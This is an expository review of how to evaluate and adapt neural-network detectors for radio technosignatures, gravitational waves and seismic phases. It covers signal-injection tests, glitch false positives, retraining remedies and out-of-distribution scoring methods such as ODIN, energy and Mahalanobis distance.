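Nobody has a recording of an extraterrestrial transmitter, so radio astronomers have to use injection tests to measure recall. To recognise interference, they point the telescope at a star and then away from it, three times each, which gives three "ON" recordings and three "OFF" recordings. A signal from the star should appear only in the ON recordings. Interference from the ground usually appears in all six, since it reaches the telescope wherever it points. In one survey of 1,327 stars, search software found 51 million hits. Comparing ON with OFF recordings reduced these to 6,154 groups of hits, and manual inspection ruled out all of them.

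*Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (Imran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests a radio detector that uses only the ON recordings, which are half of the evidence. The detector follows a public baseline for a competition that Breakthrough Listen, a search for extraterrestrial technology, ran on the website Kaggle. Imran trained the detector once and then tested it with 15,000 injections.

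The detector was competent by the usual measure, scoring a recording with a signal higher than one without about 85% of the time. Imran set the threshold at 0.1309 so that 99% of the signal-free recordings in the validation data scored below it. At that threshold, the detector found 663 of the 1,200 signals from the competition, a baseline recall of 0.5525.

Imran then drew ten artificial shapes onto 300 signal-free recordings from the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia, at five brightness levels (amplitudes) ranging from 0.25 to 4 times the standard deviation of the noise. Five shapes represented possible transmitters and went only into the ON recordings, while the other five represented interference and went into all six. Many of the shapes are lines whose frequency drifts over time.

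| Injected shape | Recordings | Highest share reported at any amplitude | Share reported at amplitude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, drifting 60 channels | ON only | 0.410 | 0.020 |
| Smooth curve | ON only | 0.533 | 0.017 |
| S-shaped line | ON only | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Pulsed line | ON only | near 0.013 | near 0.013 |
| Burst that sweeps across frequencies | ON only | near 0.013 | near 0.013 |
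| Straight line, drifting 45 channels | All six | 0.627 | 0.020 |
| Constant line, comb of lines, flickering line, broadband burst | All six | near 0.013 | near 0.013 |

With nothing injected, the detector reported a signal in 4 of the 300 recordings, a rate of 0.013. It detected pulsed lines and sweeping bursts at about the same rate, however bright they were. There was no sign of this in the competition's own test data.

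Imran had predicted that recall would fall as the shapes became less like the training signals, but recall was highest for the S-shaped line, which was expected to rank in the middle. S-shaped lines may have been in the training data, since Imran had assumed the order without measuring which shapes the data contained, and the competition's organisers say that not all their signals were straight lines. The result therefore does not show that the detector handles unfamiliar signals well. Anyone planning an injection test should first check what is in the training data.

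The highest false positive rate came from interference in the form of a straight line drifting 45 channels, which the detector reported as a signal in 62.7% of recordings at an amplitude of 0.5. The detector never receives the OFF recordings, so it would have given the same scores if the line had appeared only when the telescope pointed at the star. Imran would then have counted these reports as correct, so 62.7% is also the detector's recall for a signal of the same shape and amplitude.

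For the same reason, the low rates for the other four kinds of interference are not evidence that the detector can recognise interference. It could use only shape to classify its inputs, and it also rejected the pulsed line, which represented a genuine signal.

Imran's result concerns this public baseline, not machine-learning searches in general. A 2023 search of 820 stars, for example, compared ON and OFF recordings as part of its method.

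#### Bright signals that the detector missed

For several signal shapes, the detector missed more signals as they got brighter, although brighter signals should be easier to find. Even for a nearly straight, slowly drifting line of the kind in the training data, recall fell from 0.590 at an amplitude of 0.5 to 0.090 at an amplitude of 4, in tests with 100 injections each. Adding a bright line that drifted 60 channels still raised a recording's score in 94% of cases, but by less than adding a fainter line did.

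Imran offers two possible explanations but tested neither. The competition's organisers rescaled each recording after adding a signal, which made the background fainter when the signal was bright. Imran added signals to recordings that had already been rescaled, so the bright ones may have been unlike any training signal. However, a rough calculation suggests that this effect is small, because rescaling a recording with a line of amplitude 4 would shrink its background by only about 6%.

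The other possibility is that interference in the training data tended to be brighter than the signals, so the detector learned to treat brightness as a sign of interference. This shortcut would have worked in the competition but would fail on a strong transmitter. Rescaling the injected recordings and scoring them again would test the first explanation. Until someone does this, the fall in recall could partly be an artefact of how Imran added the signals.

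To see why the detector missed some shapes, Imran used Grad-CAM, a method that maps which parts of an image most affected a network's output. For pulsed lines, the highlighted areas followed the injected path. In 10 of 12 examples, erasing the areas that Grad-CAM ranked highest raised the detector's score more than erasing random areas did. The network apparently responded to the pulses, but parts of them lowered its score instead of raising it. Twelve examples are too few to determine how strong this effect is.

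The injections were also simplified, in that each signal followed the same path in all three ON recordings, whereas a real one would have kept drifting between them. About four in five of the backgrounds came from the detector's training data. An injection test also covers only the shapes that someone thought of, and a real transmitter or a new kind of interference could look like none of the ten.

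### Injecting unfamiliar noise

Gravitational-wave researchers have run similar tests with glitches. In *Rapid identification of time-frequency domain gravitational wave signals from binary black holes*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find black-hole mergers in images of frequency against time, without training it on glitches. They then tested it on 200 "blip" glitches from LIGO data, which last about a hundredth of a second and look much like the merger of two heavy black holes.

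The network reported ten of the 200 blips as signals, or 5%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. On nearly 20,000 samples of noise without injected signals, its false positive rate was 0.26%, about a twentieth of the rate for blips. Someone who knew only the lower figure would greatly underestimate the number of false positives on a day with many glitches.

How often a detector mistakes a glitch for a signal depends heavily on the kind of glitch. Zhan, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The response of the Convolutional Neural Network to the transient noise*, tested a network on three kinds of simulated glitches, with 1,000 of each. Two kinds, a simple pulse and an oscillation that swells and fades, produced about as many false positives as ordinary noise. The third, a "ring-down" glitch that starts abruptly and then dies away like a struck bell, produced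 far more.

False positives were concentrated among glitches with frequencies between 40 and 300 Hz, the range that contains most of the power of the simulated mergers in the training data. The network could mistake more than 30% of glitches in this range for signals. To find out why, Zhan and colleagues filtered merger signals to keep only part of their frequency range. The network still accepted 91.4% of them when only 30 to 60 Hz remained, which contains the black holes' approach but not the merger itself. Part of the pattern was evidently enough for a detection, so a glitch may only have to match part of it to be mistaken for a signal.

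Imran's interference result fits this. The one kind of interference that the detector accepted closely resembled a signal, and it rejected the odder shapes. A noise test should therefore include disturbances close to the signals a detector was trained to find. Random or bizarre noise may give a reassuringly low false positive rate. (Retraining on glitches can reduce these errors, but a new kind of glitch then needs a new test.)

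Both gravitational-wave tests are a few years old, and Zhan and colleagues simulated both the noise and the glitches. *Survey of Novel Deep Learning Architectures for Denoising Gravitational-wave Signals* (2026) tested a network on about 12 hours of real noise from the LIGO detector at Hanford, Washington. The network's output was near zero for most of the 43,083 stretches of noise. Almost all of the few stretches with high outputs contained glitches, and the outputs for noise overlapped with those for injected signals only in these few stretches.

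Testing on selected glitches measures how likely a detector is to accept a glitch, while testing on continuous noise measures how often it makes false reports. The 5% in Wang and colleagues' test is the chance that the network accepts a blip. To work out how often that will happen, an operator also needs to know how common blips are. If there were two an hour, the network would make an average of one false report every ten hours from blips alone. Continuous noise includes glitches at their natural rate, but a short recording may miss the rare ones. Even if a detector made no false reports in 12 hours, an operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that it makes fewer than about one every four hours.

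The 2026 test used one LIGO detector, so it left out the usual check for a matching signal at a second. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the scores from the two LIGO sites, since the same glitch rarely appears at both. Their network found 59 of 73 real mergers in LIGO's third observing run, but they counted a detection at either site. That rule helps with faint signals but gives no protection against glitches, so a user can't expect both that recall and the protection that adding the scores would provide.

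### Fixing the rules before looking at the results

Trying several thresholds on the test data and reporting only the best result makes almost any detector look better than it is. Myren and colleagues avoided this by choosing thresholds on data from central Italy and applying them unchanged to the north and south, so their test also covers whether the thresholds still work in a new place.

Picking out the most striking of several results causes the same problem. Imran's detector reported one kind of interference at a rate of 0.627 and found genuine signals at a rate of 0.5525, and Imran concludes only that the two rates are comparable. The difference has a p-value of 0.018 when tested on its own, but 0.627 was the highest rate among five amplitudes, and allowing for that choice raises the p-value to about 0.09.

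Imran's attempt to repair the detector shows why it also helps to write down what counts as success. The repair was a filter that checked each detection against the OFF recordings the detector had ignored. It averaged each frequency channel over time, subtracted the OFF average from the ON average, smoothed the result and took the largest difference. The filter discarded the detection if this difference was below 1.0266, a level that only 1% of empty recordings exceeded. Before running it, Imran required that the false positive rate fall and that recall drop by no more than 10 percentage points.

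The filter easily met the first condition. For the 45-channel interference at an amplitude of 0.5, it cut the false positive rate by 99%, from 0.627 to 0.007. But it kept only 25 of the 1,775 genuine signals, or 1.4%. It also kept 1.2% of the interference and was set to keep 1% of empty recordings, so it barely distinguished among the three.

Averaging over time caused most of the failure. A line that drifts across 60 channels spends only a short time in each, so averaging leaves about 5% of its amplitude in any one channel. Even at an amplitude of 4, the resulting difference between ON and OFF is about 0.2, which is far below the filter's threshold and barely above the 0.185 typical of empty recordings. Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem, because the filter's measure ranked a genuine signal above a false detection of the 45-channel interference only 60% of the time,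 where chance is 50%.

Older search programs add up the power along a line's path before comparing ON with OFF, which avoids the dilution. Imran suggests doing the same here but did not test it, so the failure shows a problem with this filter but does not rule out using OFF recordings after the fact. The filter would have appeared successful if it had been judged only by its false positive rate.

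Criteria set in advance can also be too strict. Imran required that erasing the three areas Grad-CAM ranked highest remove at least half of the rise in score caused by an injection, in at least 9 of 12 examples. None of the three groups of detected signals met this standard; the best group had 7 examples that did. Erasing the six highest-ranked areas removed 68% to 85% of the rise, while erasing random areas removed at most 12%. This is evidence that the highlighted areas affected the score, but Imran tried six areas only after three had failed, so the result needs confirmation on new examples.

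### Training more than once

Two neural networks with the same design and the same data will perform differently, because each starts training with random internal numbers and receives its examples in random order. Myren and colleagues set out to measure how much performance varies.

They trained PhaseNet on Italian data in three ways: from scratch, from a network already trained on STEAD, and from that same network with half of it frozen. With each method, they used data from 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of the central clusters, which averaged 8,878 earthquake recordings each. They made each selection of clusters at random 12 times and trained four networks on every selection, for a total of 720 networks.

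Recall improved most between one and three clusters and only slowly after that. From three clusters upwards, chance in training caused most of the variation in F1 scores, more than the choice of clusters did. Variation from both sources shrank as the amount of data grew. Results are therefore most uncertain for a developer with one small dataset, who may also have little data for measuring that uncertainty.

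Myren and colleagues then worked out how often a single comparison would mislead. They considered a developer who has one cluster of data, trains one network by each method and keeps the one with the highest recall. Each of the three methods had four trained networks, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely outcomes. Averaged over the 12 sets of data, the half-frozen network came first in 2.0% of outcomes, although its average recall was substantially worse than that of the other two. This risk is small because the averages were far apart, and it would be higher for methods with similar averages.

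In the 2021 comparison, EQTransformer's average detection score was only 0.007 higher than PhaseNet's. Münchmeyer and colleagues tried three learning rates, which set how much a network changes at each training step, but did not report repeated runs with the same settings. They also note that some training runs for one of the other models failed and that retraining might improve its results. A difference of 0.007 is therefore weak grounds for preferring EQTransformer, but the failure of all the regional models on distant earthquakes is much too large and consistent to be luck.

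Imran trained the detector only once, so the error bars reflect the limited number of injections but not the variation between training runs. Another run might well change the gap between 0.410 for steep lines and 0.533 for curves, or even the ranking of the shapes.

Repeating the training can't reveal errors that come from the data or the design, because every copy shares them. Networks trained on the same faulty labels can agree closely and still be wrong. Training Imran's detector a hundred times would show how much the rate of 0.627 varies, but none of the copies would have access to the OFF recordings.

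## Training and adapting models for unfamiliar conditions

When a detector fails in a new place or on a new instrument, its developer can change the data it receives, retrain it, or do both. The choice depends largely on how many labelled recordings exist from the new setting. A new site may have none, so it makes sense to start with the remedies that need the fewest.

### Changing the input instead of the network

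Münchmeyer and colleagues improved the detection of distant earthquakes by giving their networks fewer samples per second. In *From Labquakes to Megathrusts* (2024), Shi, Meier and colleagues developed this idea into a general method, called rescaling, for earthquakes of almost any size.

Resampling a seismic record can make an unfamiliar earthquake look more like those in a model's training data. Suppose the P and S waves of a tiny, nearby earthquake arrive half a second apart. At 100 samples per second, only 50 samples separate them, which is unusual in most training data. Resampling the record to 500 samples per second adds no information, but it increases the separation to 250 samples, so the network receives what looks like an ordinary earthquake with arrivals 2.5 seconds apart. For a large or distant earthquake, lowering the sampling rate fits the long train of waves into one window.

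Rescaling relies on self-similarity, meaning that small and large earthquakes emit waves of similar shape at different frequencies. It can't help with a signal whose shape is unfamiliar on every time scale. For example, resampling volcanic tremor that lacks sharp arrivals doesn't create them.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on recordings from the Hengill geothermal field in Iceland. At a threshold of 0.1, EQTransformer missed 28,475 of about 200,000 earthquake recordings, and they tried four remedies on the missed recordings. Rescaling recovered more than 95%, combining several pickers about 80%, shifting the windows about 20%, and filtering the data into frequency bands about 1%. All four together recovered 100%.

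These gains look larger than they are because the test set contains only failures, so recall starts at zero. Over all 200,000 recordings, rescaling would raise recall from about 86% to 99%, assuming the network kept its existing picks.

On 9,730 noise recordings from the same stations, however, rescaling raised the number of false picks from 12 to 539, and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 5.5%. This is a 45-fold increase, though Shi and colleagues do not consider it significant, and the new rate exceeds the 5% that Münchmeyer and colleagues would accept even in an active region. Most of the false picks scored just over 0.1, and a threshold of 0.3 would bring the rate below 1%. But the recall of more than 95% was measured at a threshold of 0.1, and may be lower at 0.3.

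A test at the Utah FORGE geothermal site is more convincing, because the researchers chose the rescaling rate beforehand, using recordings of small explosive charges fired in a well. Eighteen geophones in boreholes recorded 4,000 samples per second, and rescaling stretched one second of data to fill EQTransformer's 60-second window. The network found more than 30,000 events, including all of the roughly 3,000 in a manual catalogue. In a visual check of randomly chosen detections, over 99% were real.

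Shi and colleagues also offer several rules for combining the scores from different versions of a record. Taking the highest score at each moment finds the most waves. During ten minutes of overlapping earthquakes in Iceland, this rule increased PhaseNet's picks from 81 to 183. A manual check confirmed 143 of the 183, while the other 40 were too faint or overlapped too much with other waves to judge. Rules that require the versions to agree are less sensitive but produce fewer false picks.

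Running many versions is slow. For data recorded at 100 samples per second, the work grows with the number of models, the number of frequency bands and the sum of the rescaling rates. The test on overlapping earthquakes used two frequency bands and nine rates that add up to 68, so it needed about 136 times the computation of a single run. Shi and colleagues recommend finding a few good settings on a small sample first.

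#### Averaging over altered copies

Test-time augmentation feeds a trained network several altered copies of a recording and combines the outputs. *Test-Time Augmentations and Quality Controls for Improving Regional Seismic Phase Picking* tested it on Pn waves, which travel along the top of the Earth's mantle and are hard to time at distances of about 200 to 2,000 km. The test ran PickNet and PhaseNet on 180,000 recordings from a worldwide dataset that neither network had trained on.

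| Method | PickNet picks within 0.5 s | PhaseNet picks within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording only | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| Average over 13 time shifts | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| Average over 21 rotations | 49.7% | 46.1% |
| Average over 8 frequency bands | 53.9% | 48.8% |
| Original recording, unstable picks discarded | 63.2% | 53.0% |

Filtering was the only change that clearly helped, although it had recovered almost nothing in Iceland. Many of the Icelandic earthquakes were too short for the network, and filtering can't fix that. The other test involved faint Pn waves, which often stand out better in one frequency band than in another.

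Discarding unstable picks helped much more. The procedure dropped a pick if the times from the original recording and the three averages had a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds or more. This removed about 24% of PickNet's picks. Judging from the figures, only about one in twenty of those had been within half a second of the analyst's mark. The remaining picks are more accurate because the procedure removed the hard cases, so a study that needs arrivals from noisy or distant stations may lose the data most important to it.

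The procedure also depends on a physics-based constraint. It takes an earthquake that is already in a catalogue, calculates when the wave should arrive, and picks the time with the highest score within three seconds of that prediction. A random guess in that six-second window would be within half a second of the true arrival about one time in six. The constraint prevents large errors, but the method can't discover new earthquakes. If errors in the model of wave speeds in the Earth shift the predicted arrival by more than three seconds, the true arrival falls outside the window.

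### Adding noise from the site

Noise recordings are easier to collect than labelled earthquakes because most of a station's record contains no earthquakes. In *Picking Induced Seismicity with Deep Learning (piSDL)*, Heuel, Maurer and colleagues (2025) used noise recordings to adapt PhaseNet to induced earthquakes, which are caused by human activities such as geothermal drilling and mining. They trained on 171,182 recordings of 40,576 mostly small earthquakes, many of them induced, from France, Germany, Switzerland and Canada.

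Researchers compared three neural networks on half an hour of data from twelve stations around a geothermal plant at Rittershoffen, France. The record contained two earthquakes, with 14 P and 14 S arrivals in total.

| Network | P picks | S picks | Earthquakes after association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PhaseNet | 118 | 97 | 1 |
| Trained on the new earthquakes, without noise recordings | 524 | 478 | 12 |
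| Trained on the new earthquakes and 35,000 noise recordings | 33 | 36 | 2 |

Both new networks picked all 28 arrivals, but the one trained without noise recordings also made so many false picks that the real ones were hard to find. Like the original PhaseNet, it had been trained only on windows that contained an earthquake.

To find out how much noise to add, Heuel and colleagues trained ten networks with each of 13 amounts, from zero to 60,000 recordings, drawn equally from Rittershoffen and STEAD. They tested each network on six hours of continuous data and found that adding noise recordings equal to about 5 to 15% of the number of earthquake recordings reduced false picks. As they added more, the networks made fewer picks of any kind. One of their networks missed some arrivals in unusual noise, and they suspect it had learned to classify such arrivals as noise.

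The noise recordings may contain earthquakes. The researchers took random 30-second windows in which their catalogue listed no event, and they could not check tens of thousands of them by eye. If a window contained a small earthquake missing from the catalogue, the network would learn to ignore others like it. The researchers also never compared local noise with STEAD noise alone, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from noise recorded at the site.

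Over a full month, the reduction in false picks was much smaller. The original PhaseNet made 127,761 P picks in January 2024, an average of 86 per half hour, and the network in the last row of the table made 118,226, an average of 79. That network found 37 earthquakes, which could account for at most 444 P picks at twelve stations, so more than 99% of its picks belonged to no earthquake in its own catalogue. Association removed these picks by requiring at least ten that fit a common source. The improvement over the month therefore came mainly from finding more real arrivals.

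### Adding labelled events

In that month the original PhaseNet found 20 earthquakes and SeisComp, a conventional monitoring program, found 24. Three new networks, trained with different amounts of noise, found 35, 37 and 39. Heuel and colleagues report an improvement of up to 62% over the conventional catalogue, based on the network that found 39. But their hand-checked catalogue contained only 37 events, so at least two of that network's detections are not in it. The checked catalogue also started from PhaseNet's detections, so it would lack any earthquake that PhaseNet missed. The local noise recordings apparently came from the same month as the test, which could make the networks look somewhat better than they would in another season.

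Local noise could not replace local earthquakes in the training data. When Heuel and colleagues removed the Rittershoffen earthquakes, about 14% of the recordings, the number of detected events fell from 37 to 22. That is close to the 20 that the original PhaseNet detected, even though the remaining training data included induced earthquakes from other geothermal sites in the same region.

A developer with few labelled events can use transfer learning, which starts from a network trained on other data instead of from random numbers. At Rittershoffen, this raised the original PhaseNet from 20 events to 31. A version trained on STEAD went from 6 to 39, which is as many as the best network trained from scratch. How well a network works in a new setting before retraining is evidently a poor guide to how well it will work afterwards. (Each of these figures comes from one trained network, so a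 difference of two or three events means little.)

#### A new instrument

Seismometers on the ocean floor pose a harder problem because they record whale song, ships, currents and echoes from the water's surface. Many also have a hydrophone, or underwater microphone, and a picker trained on land has no input for it. PickBlue adapts PhaseNet and EQTransformer by adding the hydrophone as a fourth channel and training both models on about 90,000 P and 63,000 S arrivals from 15 deployments.

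Networks trained only on land recordings had typical P-wave timing errors three to eleven times as large as those of networks trained on ocean-floor recordings. The hydrophone accounted for some of the difference in EQTransformer but very little in PhaseNet, so most of the gain came from training on ocean-floor data.

PickBlue was also tested on a deployment off New Zealand that was not in its training data. Its PhaseNet version found 6,396 earthquakes, compared with 3,556 for a PhaseNet trained on INSTANCE. An earlier catalogue, which also used more than 20 land stations, had 2,313. This is good evidence that the training carried over to a new part of the ocean floor, although the paper does not report how many of the additional events were false.

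Pretraining on land recordings greatly improved EQTransformer. PhaseNet did about as well starting from random weights as from pretrained ones, and pretraining on STEAD made it slightly worse. The developers suspect that STEAD's recordings, all from earthquakes within 350 km of the station, were too uniform. Pretraining also had less to add because more than 150,000 labelled arrivals were available.

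Large pretrained models such as SeisLM extend transfer learning. They are trained first on seismic waveforms without using their labels, then on a smaller labelled set. This could be most useful where labels are scarce. A test of such a model on unfamiliar data has to use a region or instrument absent from both stages, because the first stage exposes the model to waveforms even though it doesn't use their labels. The test should also include an ordinary PhaseNet trained on the same labels. The PickBlue and Rittershoffen results show that a small network can do well with enough suitable data, so outperforming an untrained network would not be enough to justify using the large model.

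### Simulating earthquakes

Where there are no labelled earthquakes, a developer could simulate some. Jiang, de Laat and colleagues (2026), in *Earthquake phase picking in out-of-distribution data conditions*, propose doing this separately for each station. They use a program called AxiSEM3D to calculate how waves from nearby and distant earthquakes would travel through a three-dimensional model of the Earth. The P and S labels come from theoretical travel times refined by a traditional picker. The researchers then add the response of the station's instrument and artificial noise matched to the station's own, and retrain an existing picker on the result.

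With this approach, software can mark an arrival on the clean waveform before adding the noise, so the label stays accurate even when the noise would hide the wave from an analyst labelling by hand. Simulations can also supply records of large earthquakes, which are rare in most datasets. But Jiang and colleagues presented the method in a conference abstract without results, so its gains can't be compared with those of the other remedies.

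The artificial noise is a likely weak point. Jiang and colleagues generate it from how a station's noise power is spread across frequencies, so it can have the right average strength at every frequency and still lack the signals produced by passing lorries and electronic glitches.

An experiment with gravitational waves suggests that a network classifies real events more accurately when it is trained with recorded noise instead of simulated noise. In *Detection and Parameter Estimation of Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron-Star Mergers*, Krastev, Gill and colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort ten-second stretches of data into black-hole mergers, neutron-star mergers and noise. They tested two versions on the eleven real events then in the catalogue. The version trained with simulated random noise misclassified three, while the version trained with real LIGO noise classified all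 eleven correctly, each with a score above 99.5%. Eleven events are too few to measure the difference precisely, but recorded noise is usually available, so developers can add simulated signals, such as earthquakes, to it instead of simulating the noise as well.

### Retraining on glitches

Training on real noise did not prepare the network for every glitch. Krastev and colleagues tested it on blips, "koi fish" and scattered light, three glitch types from Gravity Spy, a project that sorts LIGO's glitches by their appearance in plots of frequency against time. The network mistook about 35% of these glitches for mergers. The researchers then added about 450 examples of each type to the training data, labelled them as noise and continued training. Afterwards the network classified every glitch in the test correctly.

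The test contained only 20 glitches of each type. With no errors in 20 attempts, the true error rate for one type could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Krastev and colleagues do not say whether the retrained network became worse at finding faint mergers. This is a real risk with blips, because a network that learns to reject them may also reject some of the mergers they resemble.

Even a perfect result on thousands of these glitches would be little evidence of how the network would handle a fourth type. In training, the network only has to learn some feature that separates the three types from mergers, such as the shortness of a blip or the shape of the arcs that scattered light makes in a frequency plot. A new type may have neither feature, and the training data doesn't determine how the network will classify it. Matching part of a merger's frequency pattern might be enough for a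 high merger score, as with the ring-down glitches in Zhan and colleagues' test.

Krastev and colleagues could have used their existing data to test how the network handles a type of glitch it was not trained on, by training it on two types and testing it on the third. Repeating this for each type would give three estimates, but even those might be too optimistic, since all three types were common enough for someone to have named them.

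### Missing channels and weak signals

People often describe a detector as "robust" without saying what it is robust to. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, a June preprint, Kurosawa (2026) separately tests whether a detector still works when some sensors fail and whether it still works when noise nearly hides the signal.

The study combined 28,462 short recordings from Japanese seismometers, an optical fibre in a Utah borehole and vibration sensors on industrial machinery, and reduced each recording to eight channels. Kurosawa trained three simple networks and a more complex one called CEPHALON, which has eight parallel branches and three separate output stages. All four used sensor dropout during training, which sets each channel to zero with probability 0.2 but always leaves at least one working. This makes a network less likely to depend on any single sensor.

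On clean data, every network scored about 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When Kurosawa removed sensor channels, the simpler networks coped with the loss as well as CEPHALON did. But when the added noise had about 1.8 times the power of the signal, CEPHALON scored 0.939, while the simpler convolutional networks scored between 0.532 and 0.572.

When a channel is missing, it contains only zeros, but the others are as clear as before, so a network can learn to rely on them. Added noise corrupts all the channels at once, so the network has no clean channel to use instead.

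Kurosawa attributes CEPHALON's tolerance of noise mainly to sensor dropout. In even stronger noise, training without it reduced the score from 0.899 to 0.603, whereas switching off the extra branches and output stages after training had only a modest effect. CEPHALON therefore needed sensor dropout, but the simpler networks also had it and still failed, so something in CEPHALON's design must matter too. Switching off the branches could miss this, because it leaves the shared first stage in place and does not undo the effects of training with all the branches. Kurosawa also says that simple detectors with sensor dropout provide much of the robustness needed in the field. That holds for missing sensors, but the preprint's own results contradict it for weak signals.

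The main tests also used artificial random noise, so a good score does not mean that a detector can reject airguns or glitches. Kurosawa found that networks trained on two of the three kinds of data failed on the third until they were given some labelled examples from it.

### Choosing a remedy

A developer first has to work out what has changed, because a fix for one problem may not help with another or may make it worse. Retraining also produces a new detector, so the old test results no longer apply.

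| What differs from the training data | What to try first | What it requires | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes are much smaller and closer, or much larger and farther away | Rescaling | A few known events to choose the rate | More false picks on noise |
| Noise is concentrated in certain frequencies | Filtering, or averaging over several frequency bands | Some knowledge of the signal's frequencies | Gains of only a few percentage points for Pn waves |
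| The site has unfamiliar background noise | Retraining with noise recordings from the site | Long recordings and a good event catalogue | The network may reject weak events |
| The instrument is new | Retraining on labelled events from similar instruments | Many labelled arrivals, or fewer with transfer learning | Land-based pretraining may not help |
| No labelled events exist | Rescaling, then simulated events in recorded noise | A model of the Earth and of the instrument | No measured gain yet from simulated earthquakes |
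| A known type of glitch causes false detections | Retraining with labelled examples of it | Hundreds of examples per type | Little protection against other types |
| Sensors sometimes fail | Sensor dropout during training | No new data | May not help with weak signals |
| The kind of event is new, such as tremor | A new class, or a separate detector | Labelled examples of that event | The next new kind of event will need the same work |
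| The station's clock is wrong | Repairing the clock or correcting the times | An independent time reference | Retraining can't correct the error |

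## Flagging unfamiliar inputs while the system runs

Developers can retrain a detector only for conditions they know about. For everything else, a running system needs the option of abstention, which means returning "unknown" instead of an interpretation. The usual design computes a familiarity score $s(x)$ for every input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the highest-scoring class}, & s(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{unknown}, & s(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

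*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) applies this rule to brain recordings of epileptic seizures, and the rule would work the same way for seismic or radio data. The hard part is finding a good $s(x)$, because every candidate relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones.

*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2025), a study of satellite images, distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar input. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the classes stay the same. In a semantic shift, the classes or the meaning of the inputs change. For PhaseNet, an earthquake at a new station is a covariate shift and volcanic tremor is a semantic one. An operator would probably want PhaseNet to pick the earthquake and abstain on the tremor, but a familiarity score may be low for both.

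### Scores from the classifier's own outputs

The simplest familiarity score is a classifier's highest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that it tends to be higher for correctly classified examples than for misclassified or OOD ones. It needs no retraining or extra data, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it a hard-to-beat baseline. But the pattern holds only on average, and individual OOD inputs can score very high.

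A phase picker has a further problem because one of its classes is noise. If the network's output for an unfamiliar signal drifts towards the average training label, the noise score will be about 0.98, and the rule will treat the signal as highly familiar. An ordinary S wave whose start is hard to time may peak at only 0.5 and be flagged. The highest softmax score measures how strongly the network favours one class over the others, rather than how unusual the input is.

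ODIN, a method from Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, adds two steps. It divides the raw outputs by a constant $T$, the temperature, before softmax. It then nudges every value of the input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top score:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log s_{\hat{y}}(x; T)\big)$$

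The familiarity score is the highest softmax score of $x'$. The method assumes that the nudge raises the scores of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. In the best-known result, ODIN cut the share of OOD images accepted as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

That figure is probably too optimistic for a monitoring station. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original method chose $\varepsilon$ from 21 values using an equal mix of familiar and OOD images, and repeated the search for each OOD dataset in the test. A station's operators cannot do this for new kinds of glitches, because they have no examples to tune on. *Generalized ODIN* changes the search so that it needs only familiar data.

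#### The energy score

Unlike softmax, the energy score keeps the overall level of the raw outputs. Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. With a temperature, the formula becomes

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k} e^{a_k(x)/T}$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the raw output for class $k$. Higher energy means a stranger input, so $-E(x)$ can serve as the familiarity score. The table shows the result for three sets of raw outputs, with $T = 1$.

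| Raw outputs | Highest softmax score | Log of the summed exponentials, $-E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −1 | 0.84 | 2.17 |
| 10, 8, 7 | 0.84 | 10.17 |
| 10, 0, −5 | 0.99995 | 10.00 |

The outputs (2, 0, −1) and (10, 8, 7) have the same differences between classes, so softmax gives them the same probabilities. ODIN's temperature doesn't separate them either, because dividing both by $T$ leaves the differences equal. The energy score separates them easily, and with a threshold of 5, the system would interpret (10, 8, 7) and abstain on (2, 0, −1).

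This works only if familiar inputs produce higher raw outputs, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The usual loss function depends only on the softmax scores, so a network could add 100 to all three raw outputs for some input without changing its loss. Trained networks often give familiar inputs higher outputs, but this is a by-product of training. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the energy as a surrogate for the negative log density of the input. The energy may be a poor surrogate if the classifier never learned to model that density.

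The last row of the table shows a more specific failure. Its raw outputs are those of the first row multiplied by five, as can happen when a strange input is amplified, and its energy score makes the input look more familiar. A detector that doesn't rescale each window could therefore accept a glitch because it is loud.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests OOD methods on images of diseased plants, presents the energy score as an improvement on the highest softmax score even without retraining. It also describes a version in which the model is retrained and penalised for giving familiar images an energy above one limit or OOD images an energy below another. This version requires OOD examples, so it has the same weakness as retraining on known glitches.

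### Distance and density

Instead of the outputs, a program can examine the features, the numbers in one of the network's late layers. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary within classes. The strangeness of an input with features $f(x)$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

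$$M(x) = \min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 3 in the first adds 9 to $M$, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second adds 25.

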